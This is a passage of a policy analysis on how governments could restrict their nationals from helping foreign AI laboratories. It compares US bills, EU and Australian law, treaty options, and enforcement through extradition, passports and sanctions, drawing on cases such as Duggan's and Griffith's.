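| Publishes a paper that the company uses | No license needed | Unclear: the bill has no exemption for publication, but Commerce's existing policy does | Probably allowed if she posts it openly; sending it to the company is banned |
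| Joins a secret project in the United States with only Americans | Not covered | Possibly covered, if courts accepted the literal wording | Not covered unless the project works for or with a Chinese entity |

If she learned that the company was building the model for Chinese military intelligence, she would need a license under current law for the first two acts.

The results under S. 321 depend entirely on the company being Chinese. If it were in Seoul, Dubai or London and had no Chinese partner, the bill would not stop her from joining it, however dangerous its work was. The ENFORCE Act would have let Commerce require a license in all three cities. Commerce would then have had to decide whether to make Americans apply before joining laboratories in friendly countries or give them a general exemption.

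Publication is the hardest case for both bills. The words "may support" in the ENFORCE Act are broad enough to cover a useful paper, but Commerce would have had strong constitutional reasons not to restrict publishing. S. 321 distinguishes rather clumsily between posting work openly and contacting someone directly. If a Chinese researcher had trouble downloading the engineer's public paper and asked for a copy, the engineer could be fined for sending it.

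### Drawing the line by recipient

A rule based on the recipient is the easiest for an engineer to follow, because she normally knows who pays her and doesn't have to estimate what a finished model will be able to do. But defining the recipient as a whole country causes problems. S. 321 would prohibit harmless work and joint safety research with China, while any laboratory outside China could still hire Americans unless it worked with Chinese partners.

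A short list of named laboratories would affect fewer harmless jobs, but a company can change its name or hire through a subsidiary. BIS ran into a similar problem with chips. Under its November rule, it expects suppliers to obtain information about the direct and indirect ownership of their data center customers, so that companies cannot avoid the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. An engineer with a job offer from a new company in Singapore will find it much harder to investigate a chain of owners than a chip supplier, which can employ people to do it.

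### Drawing it by capability

The ENFORCE Act would tie controls more closely to how dangerous an AI system is. It could apply to a bioweapons-capable model in any country without covering a restaurant's booking system. Its coverage also wouldn't depend on how much computing power the developer had used, so a laboratory could not avoid the controls by training more efficiently.

People have to decide whether to take a job before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The bill tried to address this by including systems with foreseeable abilities, but two competent engineers could disagree about what was foreseeable, and one who guessed wrong might commit a crime. Even finished models are hard to judge. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards after showing it to the government, and within days the Commerce Department decided it was too dangerous for foreigners to use.

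A capability test would also cover some people whose work reduces the danger. An American who helps a foreign bank find security flaws in its software may be developing a tool that a hacker would want. A researcher who builds a deceptive model to learn how to detect deception may be doing the same. Commerce could license such work, but it would need staff who could distinguish it from dangerous work.

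The bill might not have covered research that improves no particular model. If an engineer showed a foreign laboratory a better way to train models in general, and the laboratory had not yet started on a dangerous one, Commerce would have trouble saying which "specific" covered system she had supported. The bill's separate power over emerging technologies might have covered her method, but only after officials had identified it as an emerging technology.

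### Drawing it by training compute

A laboratory planning a training run knows roughly how many operations it will take, so it could tell its American employees whether they needed a license. The threshold of 10^26 operations would have excluded nearly every university and small company at the time Commerce chose it.

The rule would also have exempted research that needs only a few chips. An engineer could invent a method through such research, and a large laboratory might use it in its next big model months after she left. She would need no license if the rule covered only work on training runs above the threshold. Extending the rule to research that such runs might later use would leave it without a clear limit.

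A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Better methods let laboratories build equally capable models with fewer operations, so dangerous systems can fall below it. Faster chips bring ordinary projects above it. By National Law Review's figures, exceeding the November rule's capacity limit takes 758 of Nvidia's H100s but only 223 of its newer B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one would have dealt with part of the second problem by lifting controls on models that no longer gave anyone an advantage.

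Compute and capability are probably better tests for officials choosing which laboratories to list than for engineers deciding whether to accept a job. Once BIS had evidence that a foreign laboratory had carried out a very large training run or built a dangerous model, it could list the laboratory, publish its name, and require Americans working there to apply for a license or leave by a set date. But an engineer who had helped the laboratory reach that point over the previous year would not have broken any law.

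## Other countries' nationals and treaty duties to bind them

The US-person rules do not apply to an engineer who grew up in Hangzhou, has never lived in the United States and works for a Chinese laboratory, and the ENFORCE Act would not have applied to her either. To estimate the size of the field, Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 people credited with six leading models. The three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, accounted for 544 of them, about a fifth. The share of researchers who are not US persons is probably larger than that, because American companies also employ people in cities such as London.

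Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even if an American halt kept every American from helping foreigners, it might therefore gain little time unless other governments restricted their own people too. Some already control technical assistance, but mainly for weapons and military work.

### The EU rule follows residence

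The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) controls exports of dual-use items and addresses technical assistance separately in Article 8. Its definition of assistance is about as broad as Part 810's and covers any technical service, including advice, training and "transmission of working knowledge or skills", whether in person, by email or over the phone. The AI engineer's advice on the failing training run would easily meet this definition.

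The regulation applies to people based on where they are or where they live, whatever their nationality. It covers anyone who provides help from EU territory to a country outside the EU, and EU residents who provide help while abroad or to a visitor from outside the EU. A Brazilian who lives in Paris therefore has to comply, even on a business trip to Jakarta, but a French citizen who has settled in Singapore and works there does not.

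The University of Liège's *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance* gives the example of a foreign researcher who works on listed items at a European laboratory and helps her home laboratory by video call. She falls under Article 8 although she is not an EU citizen.

Article 8 is much narrower in what it requires. A provider needs permission if her help relates to an item on the EU's dual-use list and the authorities have told her that the item may be intended for one of three uses:

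- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that can carry them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU illegally.

If she already knows about such a use, she must notify the authorities, who then decide whether she needs permission. An American in the same position would need a license for weapons work without any official first having to decide so, even if the work involved no listed item. EU governments can close part of this gap by using Article 8(4), which the University of Liège calls a catch-all clause, to extend the controls to unlisted items.

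General-purpose AI normally falls outside Article 8, even if the EU lists it, because the article applies only when one of those three uses is involved. An engineer in Berlin can help a Chinese company improve a chatbot. She might even be allowed to improve a model for the intelligence service of an embargoed country, because the regulation defines military end use in terms of listed military goods and the equipment for making them.

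Another gap concerns surveillance tools. Article 5 can require a license to export unlisted tools intended for internal repression, but repression is not among the uses that trigger Article 8's controls on assistance.

Even where Article 8 applies, it exempts public information, basic scientific research and help to countries on an approved list. Each member state issues its own licenses and sets its own penalties. A European can also escape Article 8 by moving abroad permanently, whereas an American must give up her citizenship to escape section 744.6.

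The regulation also applies directly in Northern Ireland, according to the UK government's *NTE 2021/12* (2021). Britain has its own controls on help with weapons of mass destruction, a category that does not include general-purpose AI as such.

### German rocket experts in Egypt

West Germany debated in the 1960s whether to control its citizens' work abroad. German rocket scientists and technicians were working on an Egyptian arms program directed against Israel, which the historical article *Agenten Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahle* (2016) dates to between 1958 and 1969. Israel formally asked the West German government to stop them. On April 4, 1963, members of three parties condemned the work and promised measures to ban it, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency report *German Deputies Ask Bonn Government to Check Scientists in Egypt* (1963).

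The constitution seemed to offer a basis for a ban. Article 26 allows the state to punish acts that prepare for an offensive war, and requires government permission to make, transport or market weapons of war. In 1960 the government had sent parliament a draft law to implement the permission requirement, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu Artikel 26 Abs. 2 des Grundgesetzes (Kriegswaffengesetz)* (1960).

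The 1963 plan would have amended existing legislation, probably the law that resulted from this draft. West Germans were already forbidden to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons at home, and the amendment would have extended the ban to those working abroad.

Parliament dropped the plan about a month later. According to JTA's *Bonn Drops Plans to Deter German Scientists from Working for Egypt* (1963), leading members doubted that such a law would work. The experts were already in Egypt, where German police could not arrest them.

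Lawmakers also had constitutional concerns, and JTA's *Bill Aiming to Check German Scientists in Egypt Prepared in Bonn* relays earlier reports that they had abandoned the effort because of them. It also describes a three-party commission's new draft, which would have required permission for work on rockets and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. At the time, the news magazine Der Spiegel was reporting that Egypt employed nearly 500 well-paid German technicians.

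The West German government still had no bill before parliament in January 1964, when Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, complained about the delay. The opposition Social Democrats introduced their own bill, which would have required Germans to get permission for each job in a foreign arms factory and barred the government from granting it in certain cases. JTA's *Germans Pessimistic on Bill Aiming to Check Arms Work for Nasser* called the bill's fate uncertain because Chancellor Ludwig Erhard had questioned how well such a law would work.

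Erhard's Christian Democrats preferred passport controls. JTA's *German Parliament Gets Bill Seeking to Check Scientists in Egypt* reports that they had spent months considering whether to withdraw the passports of Germans doing war work in sensitive regions, but government spokesmen thought this raised problems for citizens' basic rights. The cabinet rejected one version of the idea and later agreed to reconsider it.

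Erhard eventually ordered the interior ministry to change the passport rules, according to JTA's *Bonn Acts on Israel's Complaint Against German Experts in Egypt*. A rocket engineer who lost his passport would have found it difficult to travel, but Egypt wanted his work and could have let him stay without one.

JTA's *Germany Cannot Prevent Scientists from Working for Nasser, Leader Says* reports that Heinrich von Brentano, who led the Christian Democrats in parliament, told an audience in Washington that Germany had no legal basis to stop its citizens from working abroad. He added that the United States was in the same position, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 already barred Americans from unapproved work on foreign plutonium production.

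The German case is discouraging for anyone who wants a similar law for AI. Parliament hesitated even though the experts were helping to build weapons, politicians from all the main parties disapproved, and an identifiable country was in danger. A ban on helping foreign AI laboratories would have to overcome the same objections with weaker evidence of harm, at least until governments agreed that frontier AI was as dangerous as rockets.

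According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Germany has a constitutional freedom to export, which entitles an exporter to a permit if the legal conditions are met, although licensing rules restrict that freedom extensively. EU law now covers assistance by people who live in Germany, but only a German national law could cover a German citizen who has settled in Cairo or Shanghai.

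### Australia's rule for former defense staff

Australia shows that a democracy can pass a law on its people's work abroad, at least for former government employees. *Legislative update*, by the Australian law firm Thomson Geer, describes reports in late 2022 that China may have approached former Australian military personnel to provide training. The defense department reviewed its rules, and Parliament passed the *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets) Act 2024*.

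Under the act, former members of the permanent forces, reservists who served full time, and former civil servants in the defense department or the submarine agency need permission to do any work, paid or unpaid, for a foreign military or government body. Other Australian citizens and permanent residents need permission only to give those bodies training on military tactics, techniques and procedures or on items on Australia's munitions list. Both rules apply outside Australia, and the maximum penalty for breaking either is 20 years in prison.

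A company counts as a government body if it is under a foreign government's control and has special legal rights or benefits because of that relationship. The government has control if, for example, it owns more than half the shares or the directors usually follow its instructions. The University of Adelaide's *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets* (2024) also counts foreign public universities in its guidance for staff. On that reading, a former army officer might need permission to teach history at a state university abroad.

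The defense minister can exempt countries from the rules, or exempt former staff based on the work they did and how long ago they did it. The minister must refuse permission if he or she reasonably believes the work would harm Australia's security, defense or international relations. Permission lasts up to three years. Applicants can make a written statement before a refusal and seek a review afterward.

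The main offenses do not mention AI, but the broad rule for former staff covers it. Unless an exemption applied, a data analyst who left the defense department last year would need permission to build a chatbot for a company controlled by a foreign government, but not to build one for a private company.

The narrower rule would rarely affect an ordinary Australian AI engineer. "Training" in the act means teaching people, so an engineer who trains a model herself is not providing "training". The rule also doesn't cover her if she teaches foreign officials about AI that is not on the munitions list, as long as she doesn't teach military tactics or methods.

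A legislature could adapt the rule for former staff to cover researchers whose companies a government has barred from frontier work. It could restrict anyone who had held a technical post at one of those companies in, say, the previous five years. Officials could identify these researchers from staff lists, and the researchers would know that the law applied to them. The law would not have to define which skills matter for frontier AI.

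The Australian restriction is easier to justify than an AI version would be, because former defense staff chose to work for the state and often had access to its secrets. Engineers who joined commercial AI companies did not choose to work for the state. To be useful, an AI version would also have to cover private foreign laboratories, which the Australian act does not cover, so it would close off many more jobs. Long restrictions might also discourage people from joining AI companies.

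### Treaties that reach individuals

Each of these laws covers only one country's people, or one bloc's residents. A treaty can require many governments to pass similar laws, but not every arms treaty does. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, the nuclear powers promise not to help other states get nuclear weapons. That promise covers what governments do, and each government decides how far to control a physicist who acts on her own.

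The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Article VII requires each member country to make it a crime for people on its territory to do anything the convention forbids governments to do. The country must also extend that law to its own nationals anywhere in the world, in conformity with international law. The convention also forbids helping anyone do prohibited work. The Netherlands must therefore have a law under which it can prosecute a Dutch chemist who advises a nerve-gas program in a country that never joined.

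Governments have carried this out unevenly. Congress passed the American law in 1998, a year after the convention took effect, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for making private companies comply with a treaty. Many other parties took longer, and in 2003 the convention's members adopted an action plan because so many still had not passed the laws that Article VII requires. A clause in an AI treaty would have the same weakness, because a party's citizens abroad would commit no crime until that party had passed its law.

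United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, applies to all states, including those that have not joined the weapons treaties. It requires governments to control materials, equipment and technology related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They must also pass laws that prohibit non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from making or acquiring these weapons and prohibit others from helping them. The EU regulation cites the resolution as one reason for controlling exports.

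The resolution is a weaker model than Article VII for controlling experts. It does not expressly require a government to extend its criminal law to nationals abroad. It also defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A scientist whom a foreign government hires for its weapons program is acting under a state's authority, so the duty to pass laws on non-state actors does not cover her.

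### What the draft superintelligence agreement restricts

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has two articles on research. Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the computing power it needs;
- ways to train AI across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or to evade the agreement's limits on training;
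- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. An international technical body would sort the restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments would have to monitor, and "prohibited" research. Each party would have to refrain from prohibited research and to prohibit and prevent it "by any entity within its jurisdiction".

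Article IX requires each party to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. To check compliance, the technical body could monitor where former researchers work. American and Chinese officials could also interview them, perhaps with someone from the researchers' home government present.

Neither article mentions nationals abroad. Whether the draft covers them depends on the word "jurisdiction", which the draft does not define. A government could argue that it has jurisdiction over its citizens everywhere, as the United States does under Part 810. Article I may support that argument, because the phrase "borders and jurisdictions" suggests that the two could differ. But the penalties in Article IX are for "domestic researchers and organizations", which suggests those inside the country.

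The drafters explain that their long list of forbidden assistance is meant to make each government responsible for the part of a cross-border project that happens in its own jurisdiction. This works if every country involved has joined the treaty, but it works badly for a researcher who moves to a country that has not.

### What a clause on nationals would add

The drafters could remove the doubt by copying Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each party would then have to criminalize prohibited AI research, and help with it, by its nationals anywhere in the world. The table shows the difference this would make if the United States and China had joined the agreement and India had not.

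| Researcher and place of work | Draft as written | With a clause on nationals |
|---|---|---|
| American in the United States | The United States must stop the work | Same |
| American in China | China must stop the work | It must also be a crime under American law |
| American in India | Unclear | The United States must make it a crime |
| Indian in the United States | The United States must stop the work | Same |
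| Indian in India | No government has a duty to stop the work | Same |

The clause would matter most for the American in India, who has made the first of the engineer's four choices. It would also cover her if she advised an Indian laboratory by video from a third country. Extradition between the parties would also be easier, because they would all have to create the same offense.

Permanent residents would be a problem because the convention's clause covers only nationals. An Indian engineer who had spent ten years at a laboratory in San Francisco could go home and immediately start prohibited work, even though he might know as much as his American colleagues. American law could restrict him as a former employee, as Australian law restricts former defense staff, but India would probably object if the United States tried to punish an Indian for working in India.

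An AI clause could cover residents as well as nationals, which would include researchers who kept their American residence while working abroad, but not those who gave it up. People could also escape a clause on nationality by changing their citizenship, as Gerald Yin did, if a country outside the agreement would accept them.

The draft's flexible definitions would also be a poor basis for criminal law. The head of the technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it for longer. This flexibility makes sense for a fast-moving field, but an American working legally in Bangalore could become a criminal overnight without having heard of the change.

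National laws could reduce this problem by punishing people only after a notice period, or only if officials had told them that their work was now prohibited. Governments could warn citizens individually only if they knew where those citizens worked. Parties could require their nationals abroad to report work on controlled research, much as Part 810 requires Americans to report generally authorized nuclear work. These reports would also help parties monitor such research in countries whose governments would not cooperate.

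### Countries outside the agreement

A treaty clause on nationals could not bind an Indian engineer in India if India did not join the treaty. This limit matters less for chemical weapons, because almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement would probably start with far fewer members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted AI development, and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

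The draft tries to discourage countries from staying out. Only parties could buy AI chips from other parties or run large groups of them. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, parties could respond with sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort with cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI hardware. Parties would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop such work in other countries.

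These measures mainly put pressure on governments, although a visa ban could target individuals. A ban might worry a researcher who wanted to visit family in California, but it would have little effect on someone who didn't want to travel to the United States.

Parties could also try to hire the researchers. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, and to a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. An Indian researcher could accept a job or a visa even if no party's criminal law covered his work in India. But a rival laboratory could offer him more money. Researchers might also exaggerate their expertise, or threaten to join a rival laboratory, to get a better offer.

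The Security Council could, in principle, bind countries that had refused to join a treaty. A resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 could require every government to prohibit private help with frontier AI. The United States and China could not pass it alone, because Britain, France and Russia could each veto it. A resolution that copied 1540's definition of a non-state actor would leave out anyone working for a government's own AI project. The Council would therefore have to prohibit help to state projects as well, and expressly require each country's law to cover its nationals abroad.

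## Enforcing the controls against someone abroad

A government can make laws for its citizens wherever they live, a power lawyers call jurisdiction to prescribe. Jurisdiction to enforce, which includes the power to arrest and search people, normally stops at the border unless the other country consents. An American in a foreign laboratory can therefore be breaking US law in a place where no US official may arrest her.

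The Supreme Court held in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932) that a citizen who moves abroad must still obey laws that Congress applies to him there. An American consul in France had served subpoenas on Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in Paris, to testify in trials arising from the Teapot Dome scandal, a bribery affair over government oil reserves. Blackmer refused to return, and a court in Washington fined him $60,000 for contempt. The Supreme Court upheld the fines.

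The United States could not bring Blackmer back from Paris, but it could collect money from him because the law let the court seize property he had left at home. An AI engineer who moves to Shenzhen could lose her savings, or her shares in her old company, the same way if they are still in American accounts.

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. American courts can still try a defendant who was kidnapped abroad. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor kidnapped by men working for US drug agents, although a judge later acquitted him. Kidnapping a researcher in Beijing would be far more dangerous, so in practice the United States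 needs the host government's help or has to wait for the suspect to travel.

### Charging someone and waiting

Prosecutors can charge a person who is abroad. They often ask a court to seal the charges so that the suspect does not know to stay away.

Gerald Brown, a former US Air Force pilot, moved to China in December 2023. Prosecutors allege that he trained Chinese military pilots there without the license that the arms regulations require. Agents arrested him in Indiana on February 25, 2026, a few weeks after he came back, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested, Charged with Providing Defense Services*. *Retired fighter pilot taught Chinese airmen secret US tactics, feds say* (Rempfer, 2026) reports that he had apparently returned to sell a condo. Brown pleaded not guilty, and a court released him on bail in April to await trial.

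A suspect's travel to a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States helps prosecutors only if their case is ready. Brown visited South Korea, which has such a treaty, in May 2024. Prosecutors had not yet charged him, although the FBI had contacted one of his colleagues by that January.

Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency researcher, was living in Singapore when the State Department refused him permission to attend a blockchain conference in North Korea. He went anyway in April 2019 and gave a talk. FBI agents arrested him that November at Los Angeles airport. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to break US sanctions, which forbid Americans to provide services to North Korea. In 2022 a judge fined him $100,000 and sentenced him to 63 months in prison, later reduced to 56.

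Griffith's case shows that someone can go to prison for giving a technical talk, even if he ships nothing. But the sanctions on North Korea are much broader than the rules on most countries, so his sentence is a poor guide to what would happen to an American who gave a similar talk in Seoul.

Sealing the charges makes an arrest more likely, but it can't deter a suspect who doesn't know about them. If prosecutors announce the charges, the suspect may quit or may just never travel again. When the government is worried about an AI project now, an early public warning might be more useful than an arrest in five years.

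### Five years or ten

Prosecutors have to charge most federal crimes within five years, but once they have an indictment, the suspect cannot escape it by waiting. Mondaq's *Senate Democrats Introduce FCPA Statute Of Limitations Bill* (2026), an article about a bribery bill, explains that in a conspiracy the five-year period starts only with the last act that furthers the plan, and that prosecutors can ask a court to pause it while they seek evidence in a foreign country. The period also stops running for a fugitive, though simply living abroad does not usually make someone a fugitive.

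Even so, prosecutors can run short of time. In September 2017, American prosecutors charged Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot accused of training Chinese pilots. The alleged offenses ended in November 2012, so the ordinary limitation period had about two months left.

In August 2026, Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to give the government ten years instead of five to bring civil and criminal cases under the Export Control Reform Act. The sponsors said Chinese technology-smuggling operations frequently take longer than five years to uncover and prosecute, according to The Siasat Daily. In February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, had urged Congress to make the same change, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Sanctions cases like Griffith's already have a ten-year limit under a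 law passed in 2024.

The sponsors' argument was about smuggled technology, but it is probably stronger for advice. A shipment leaves customs records and a machine that somebody may find, while advice may come to light only when a colleague talks or investigators gain access to an email account. The Ho scheme had run for nearly two decades before anyone was charged.

However, the bill would amend only the act that authorizes Commerce's dual-use rules. It would give prosecutors more time to charge an American who had supported Chinese military intelligence, but not a pilot accused under the arms regulations or a reactor engineer accused under Part 810, because other statutes authorize those rules.

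### Extradition and dual criminality

If the suspect lives in a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States, American prosecutors can ask that country to hand her over. The United States has no such treaty with China, Russia or the United Arab Emirates. Most treaties also require *dual criminality*, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries, usually one punishable by more than a year in prison.

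Duggan's case depended on this requirement. He moved to Australia in 2002 and became an Australian citizen in January 2012, giving up his US citizenship, according to CBS News' *Former U.S. Marine pilot accused of training Chinese aviators loses extradition appeal* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he trained Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2009 and 2012 and received about 88,000 Australian dollars. He denies this. He later worked in China for several years, and Australian police arrested him in October 2022, shortly after he returned.

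The United States relied on offenses that Australia's parliament had created only in 2018. Duggan argued that the treaty required his conduct to have been a crime in both countries when it took place. In *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia*, Federal Court judge James Stellios (2026) rejected that argument in April 2026. Under Australia's Extradition Act, a magistrate considers whether the conduct would have been an offense in Australia when the extradition request arrived, and Stellios found no stricter timing rule in the treaty.

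Someone who already lives in a country can therefore become easier to extradite. Suppose Congress makes it a crime to help certain foreign AI laboratories, and an American in Sydney does so in 2027. Australia could not extradite her if it had no similar offense. But if it created one in 2030 and the United States then requested her extradition, Australia could, by the same reasoning, send her back for what she did in 2027.

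Three of Duggan's four alleged offenses took place entirely outside the United States. The treaty requires extradition for such offenses if the requested country would punish an offense committed outside its own territory in similar circumstances. Otherwise, its government may choose to extradite. Officials advised the Australian attorney-general that he did not need to use this discretion, because the matching Australian offenses applied to citizens anywhere in the world.

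British extradition law is stricter. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed an extradition order in *El-Khouri (Appellant) v Government of the United States of America (Respondent)* because all the relevant conduct had occurred outside the United States. According to the law firm Skadden's note *El-Khouri* (2025), US prosecutors therefore had to show that British law would punish equivalent conduct outside Britain. El-Khouri was charged with insider dealing, and the British offense does not apply abroad in that way.

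An AI engineer who advised a Chinese laboratory from her flat in London would also be acting outside the United States. To extradite her, Britain would need a law against such help that applied to people acting outside Britain. A ban limited to help given in Britain would not be enough, even though she gave hers in London.

Spain refused to extradite Alejandro Cao de Benós, a Spaniard accused with Griffith who ran an association of North Korea's foreign supporters. American prosecutors allege that he helped organize the conference at which Griffith spoke. The Spanish court reportedly found no matching offense in Spanish law. Cao de Benós stayed in Spain and was not sentenced to prison over the conference, whereas Griffith, an American, received a prison sentence after he flew into Los Angeles.

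Charges under a US law on AI assistance would often fail the dual-criminality test, because other countries' laws on technical assistance mainly concern weapons and military work. If Congress acted alone, an American in France might be nearly as hard to extradite as one in China. Treaties that require members to criminalize the same conduct would help.

Prosecutors can also charge a crime that both countries recognize. Duggan faces a money laundering charge as well as the arms charges, and an engineer who took her old employer's files might be charged with stealing trade secrets. But under the usual *rule of specialty*, the United States can try a person only for the offenses for which the other country surrendered her. If Britain surrendered the engineer for theft alone, the United States could not also try her for giving unlicensed advice.

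### Political offenses and a country's own citizens

Most extradition treaties let a country refuse to surrender someone for a political offense. The term normally includes crimes directed only at the state itself, such as treason and espionage.

The exception protected Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German engineer who helped Iraq's program to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. He fled to Brazil in the 1990s when Germany sought to prosecute him for treason. Brazil arrested him, but its supreme court refused to extradite him because it considered the charge political. Schaab later returned to Germany, where a court convicted him of treason in 1999.

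Schaab's case suggests that prosecutors should choose the charge carefully. If they accuse an AI engineer of betraying her country, a foreign judge may treat the case as political. A charge of working without a license sounds more like an ordinary regulatory offense, though a judge could still decide that a dispute over which country leads in AI is political.

Some countries do not extradite their own citizens to the United States. Germany's constitution allows it to extradite Germans only to other EU countries or an international court, and Brazil's forbids the extradition of anyone born Brazilian. France also refuses to extradite its nationals, but only if they were French when the offense took place. This rule would not protect an American who became French after advising a foreign laboratory.

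These rules matter in AI because many researchers hold more than one citizenship. A French-American engineer who has returned to France is much safer from extradition than a colleague who has only ever held American citizenship. France could prosecute him, but only if his work were a crime under French law.

### How long it takes

Duggan's case has been slow even though the Australian government wants to surrender him. A magistrate found him eligible for extradition in May 2024, and the attorney-general ordered his surrender that December. He lost his Federal Court challenge 16 months later.

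On December 4, 2026, a judge stopped the ex-Marine's extradition to the United States after officials had taken him to the airport, according to The Straits Times' *US extradition of ex-Marine accused of training Chinese pilots halted at Sydney* (2026). His lawyers argued that Australia had missed a 60-day deadline for removing him. The judge barred his surrender until December 11, when a hearing was scheduled.

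Duggan had by then spent more than four years in custody without a trial, twice as long as Ho's prison sentence. The delay is a heavy punishment for someone who may turn out to be innocent. It also makes extradition less effective against a fast-moving AI project, although a jailed engineer cannot help it much further.

### Passports

The State Department can revoke an American's passport even if the holder has not been convicted of a crime. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, had campaigned to expose the agency's officers and sources. The department revoked his passport in 1979 because it considered his activities abroad a serious danger to national security and foreign policy. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation 7–2 in *Haig v. Agee* (1981).

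The department can also refuse or revoke a passport if the holder is wanted on a federal felony warrant. It can still issue a passport good only for the journey home.

Revoking a passport would be most effective against an engineer who had only American citizenship and needed a valid passport to renew her work visa. She might have to leave her laboratory without any extradition hearing. Revocation would have little effect on a dual citizen, or on anyone whose host government wanted her to stay. Agee kept traveling after his passport was revoked because Grenada and later Nicaragua gave him passports.

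Revoking an engineer's passport too early could make her harder to arrest, because if she cannot travel, she will not land at Los Angeles airport or visit a country that might extradite her. A government that wants to disrupt her work has a reason to revoke her passport, but one that wants to arrest her may prefer to let her keep it.

The government would also need a good reason in each case. The Supreme Court relied on Agee's repeated exposure of intelligence officers, which had put people in danger. An engineer improving a chatbot could argue that her case was nothing like his.

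### Sanctions and frozen assets

The Treasury Department can freeze the property of people it sanctions and forbid Americans to deal with them. Foreign banks often refuse to serve sanctioned people too, because the banks want to keep doing business in dollars. The person does not have to be a US citizen or live in a country with an extradition treaty. The Treasury could therefore sanction the engineer from Hangzhou, whom the US-person rules do not cover.

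Using sanctions against Americans is legally harder. The main sanctions statute covers property in which foreigners have an interest, although the Treasury has occasionally put a citizen on its sanctions list, such as the Al Qaeda cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in 2010. A federal appeals court later held that the Treasury had violated the Constitution by freezing an American charity's assets without a warrant. A citizen sanctioned for working at a foreign AI company would probably bring a similar claim.

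An asset freeze hurts people with assets that the US government can reach, such as a researcher who still owns shares in her old company. It would hardly affect a researcher whose new employer pays her in yuan through a Chinese bank.

The Commerce Department can use a *denial order* to bar a person from transactions involving items covered by its regulations. It issued 29 such orders in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Such an order could cause problems for an AI engineer whose new laboratory runs on American chips, but it would not forbid her from giving advice itself.

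### Pressure on employers

Pressuring the employer is often easier than pressuring the employee. Commerce's Entity List names foreign organizations to which nobody may export certain items without a license. Stratos Aviation, the Chinese company Brown worked for, is on it, according to Hindustan Times' *The former Air Force pilot who was allegedly recruited to train China’s*. So is its owner, Su Bin, who served a US prison sentence until 2017 for conspiring to steal data from American defense contractors. Being on the list did not stop Su from recruiting Western pilots afterward.

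In 2023, the United States also sanctioned the Test Flying Academy of South Africa, where Duggan allegedly gave his training. Europe Sun's *Western traitors help boost PLA pilot training* includes the school's reply that it has always obeyed the law wherever it operates. The school also claimed that American officials had tried to damage its business since 2013, when it refused to tell them about its clients. If that is true, the pressure was partly a way to get information, and the government would also need information about a foreign AI laboratory.

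Employers respond to pressure if they have something to lose. A company that sells to Americans or buys American machines may send its US staff home before the government charges anyone, as some companies did after the October 2022 chip rule. A covert project has no American customers to lose, and a state-backed laboratory that already cannot buy the best American chips would lose less by being added to the Entity List.

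### Settlement

Prosecutors can offer leniency to people who want to work in the United States again, as they did with the three men who hacked phones for the Emirati government. Limits on the men's future jobs restricted their use of the skills that had interested their foreign employer.

An AI researcher who had second thoughts after a year at a foreign laboratory might accept a similar deal. She could tell investigators what the laboratory was training, how many chips it had and which other Americans worked there. That information could be more useful to the government than her conviction, particularly if the project was secret. But she would have little reason to come forward if she expected ten years in prison.

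### Why the cases came out differently

Enforcement in these cases depended much less on how serious the help was than on where each man was when the authorities wanted him and which country's courts had to agree. Brazil refused to extradite Schaab, who had helped a dictatorship make bomb material, while Griffith went to prison after giving a conference talk.

Brown and Duggan were safe from arrest only while they stayed in China. When they left, Brown flew straight to the United States, and Duggan returned to a close American ally that had adopted a matching law while he was away.

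Nationality also mattered. *Prioritising war mongering ally over Australian citizen Dan Duggan to be extradited*, a Michael West Media article by opponents of the extradition, points out that the British government said in 2022 that British pilots who had worked alongside Duggan had broken no British law. Europe Sun, relaying a Daily Mail report, describes a gap in British law, since closed, that left the intelligence agencies powerless to act. The Michael West Media article also argues that Duggan, as an Australian, was outside US jurisdiction when the alleged acts took place. That can be right for only part of the period, since the allegations begin in 2009 and he became Australian in 2012.

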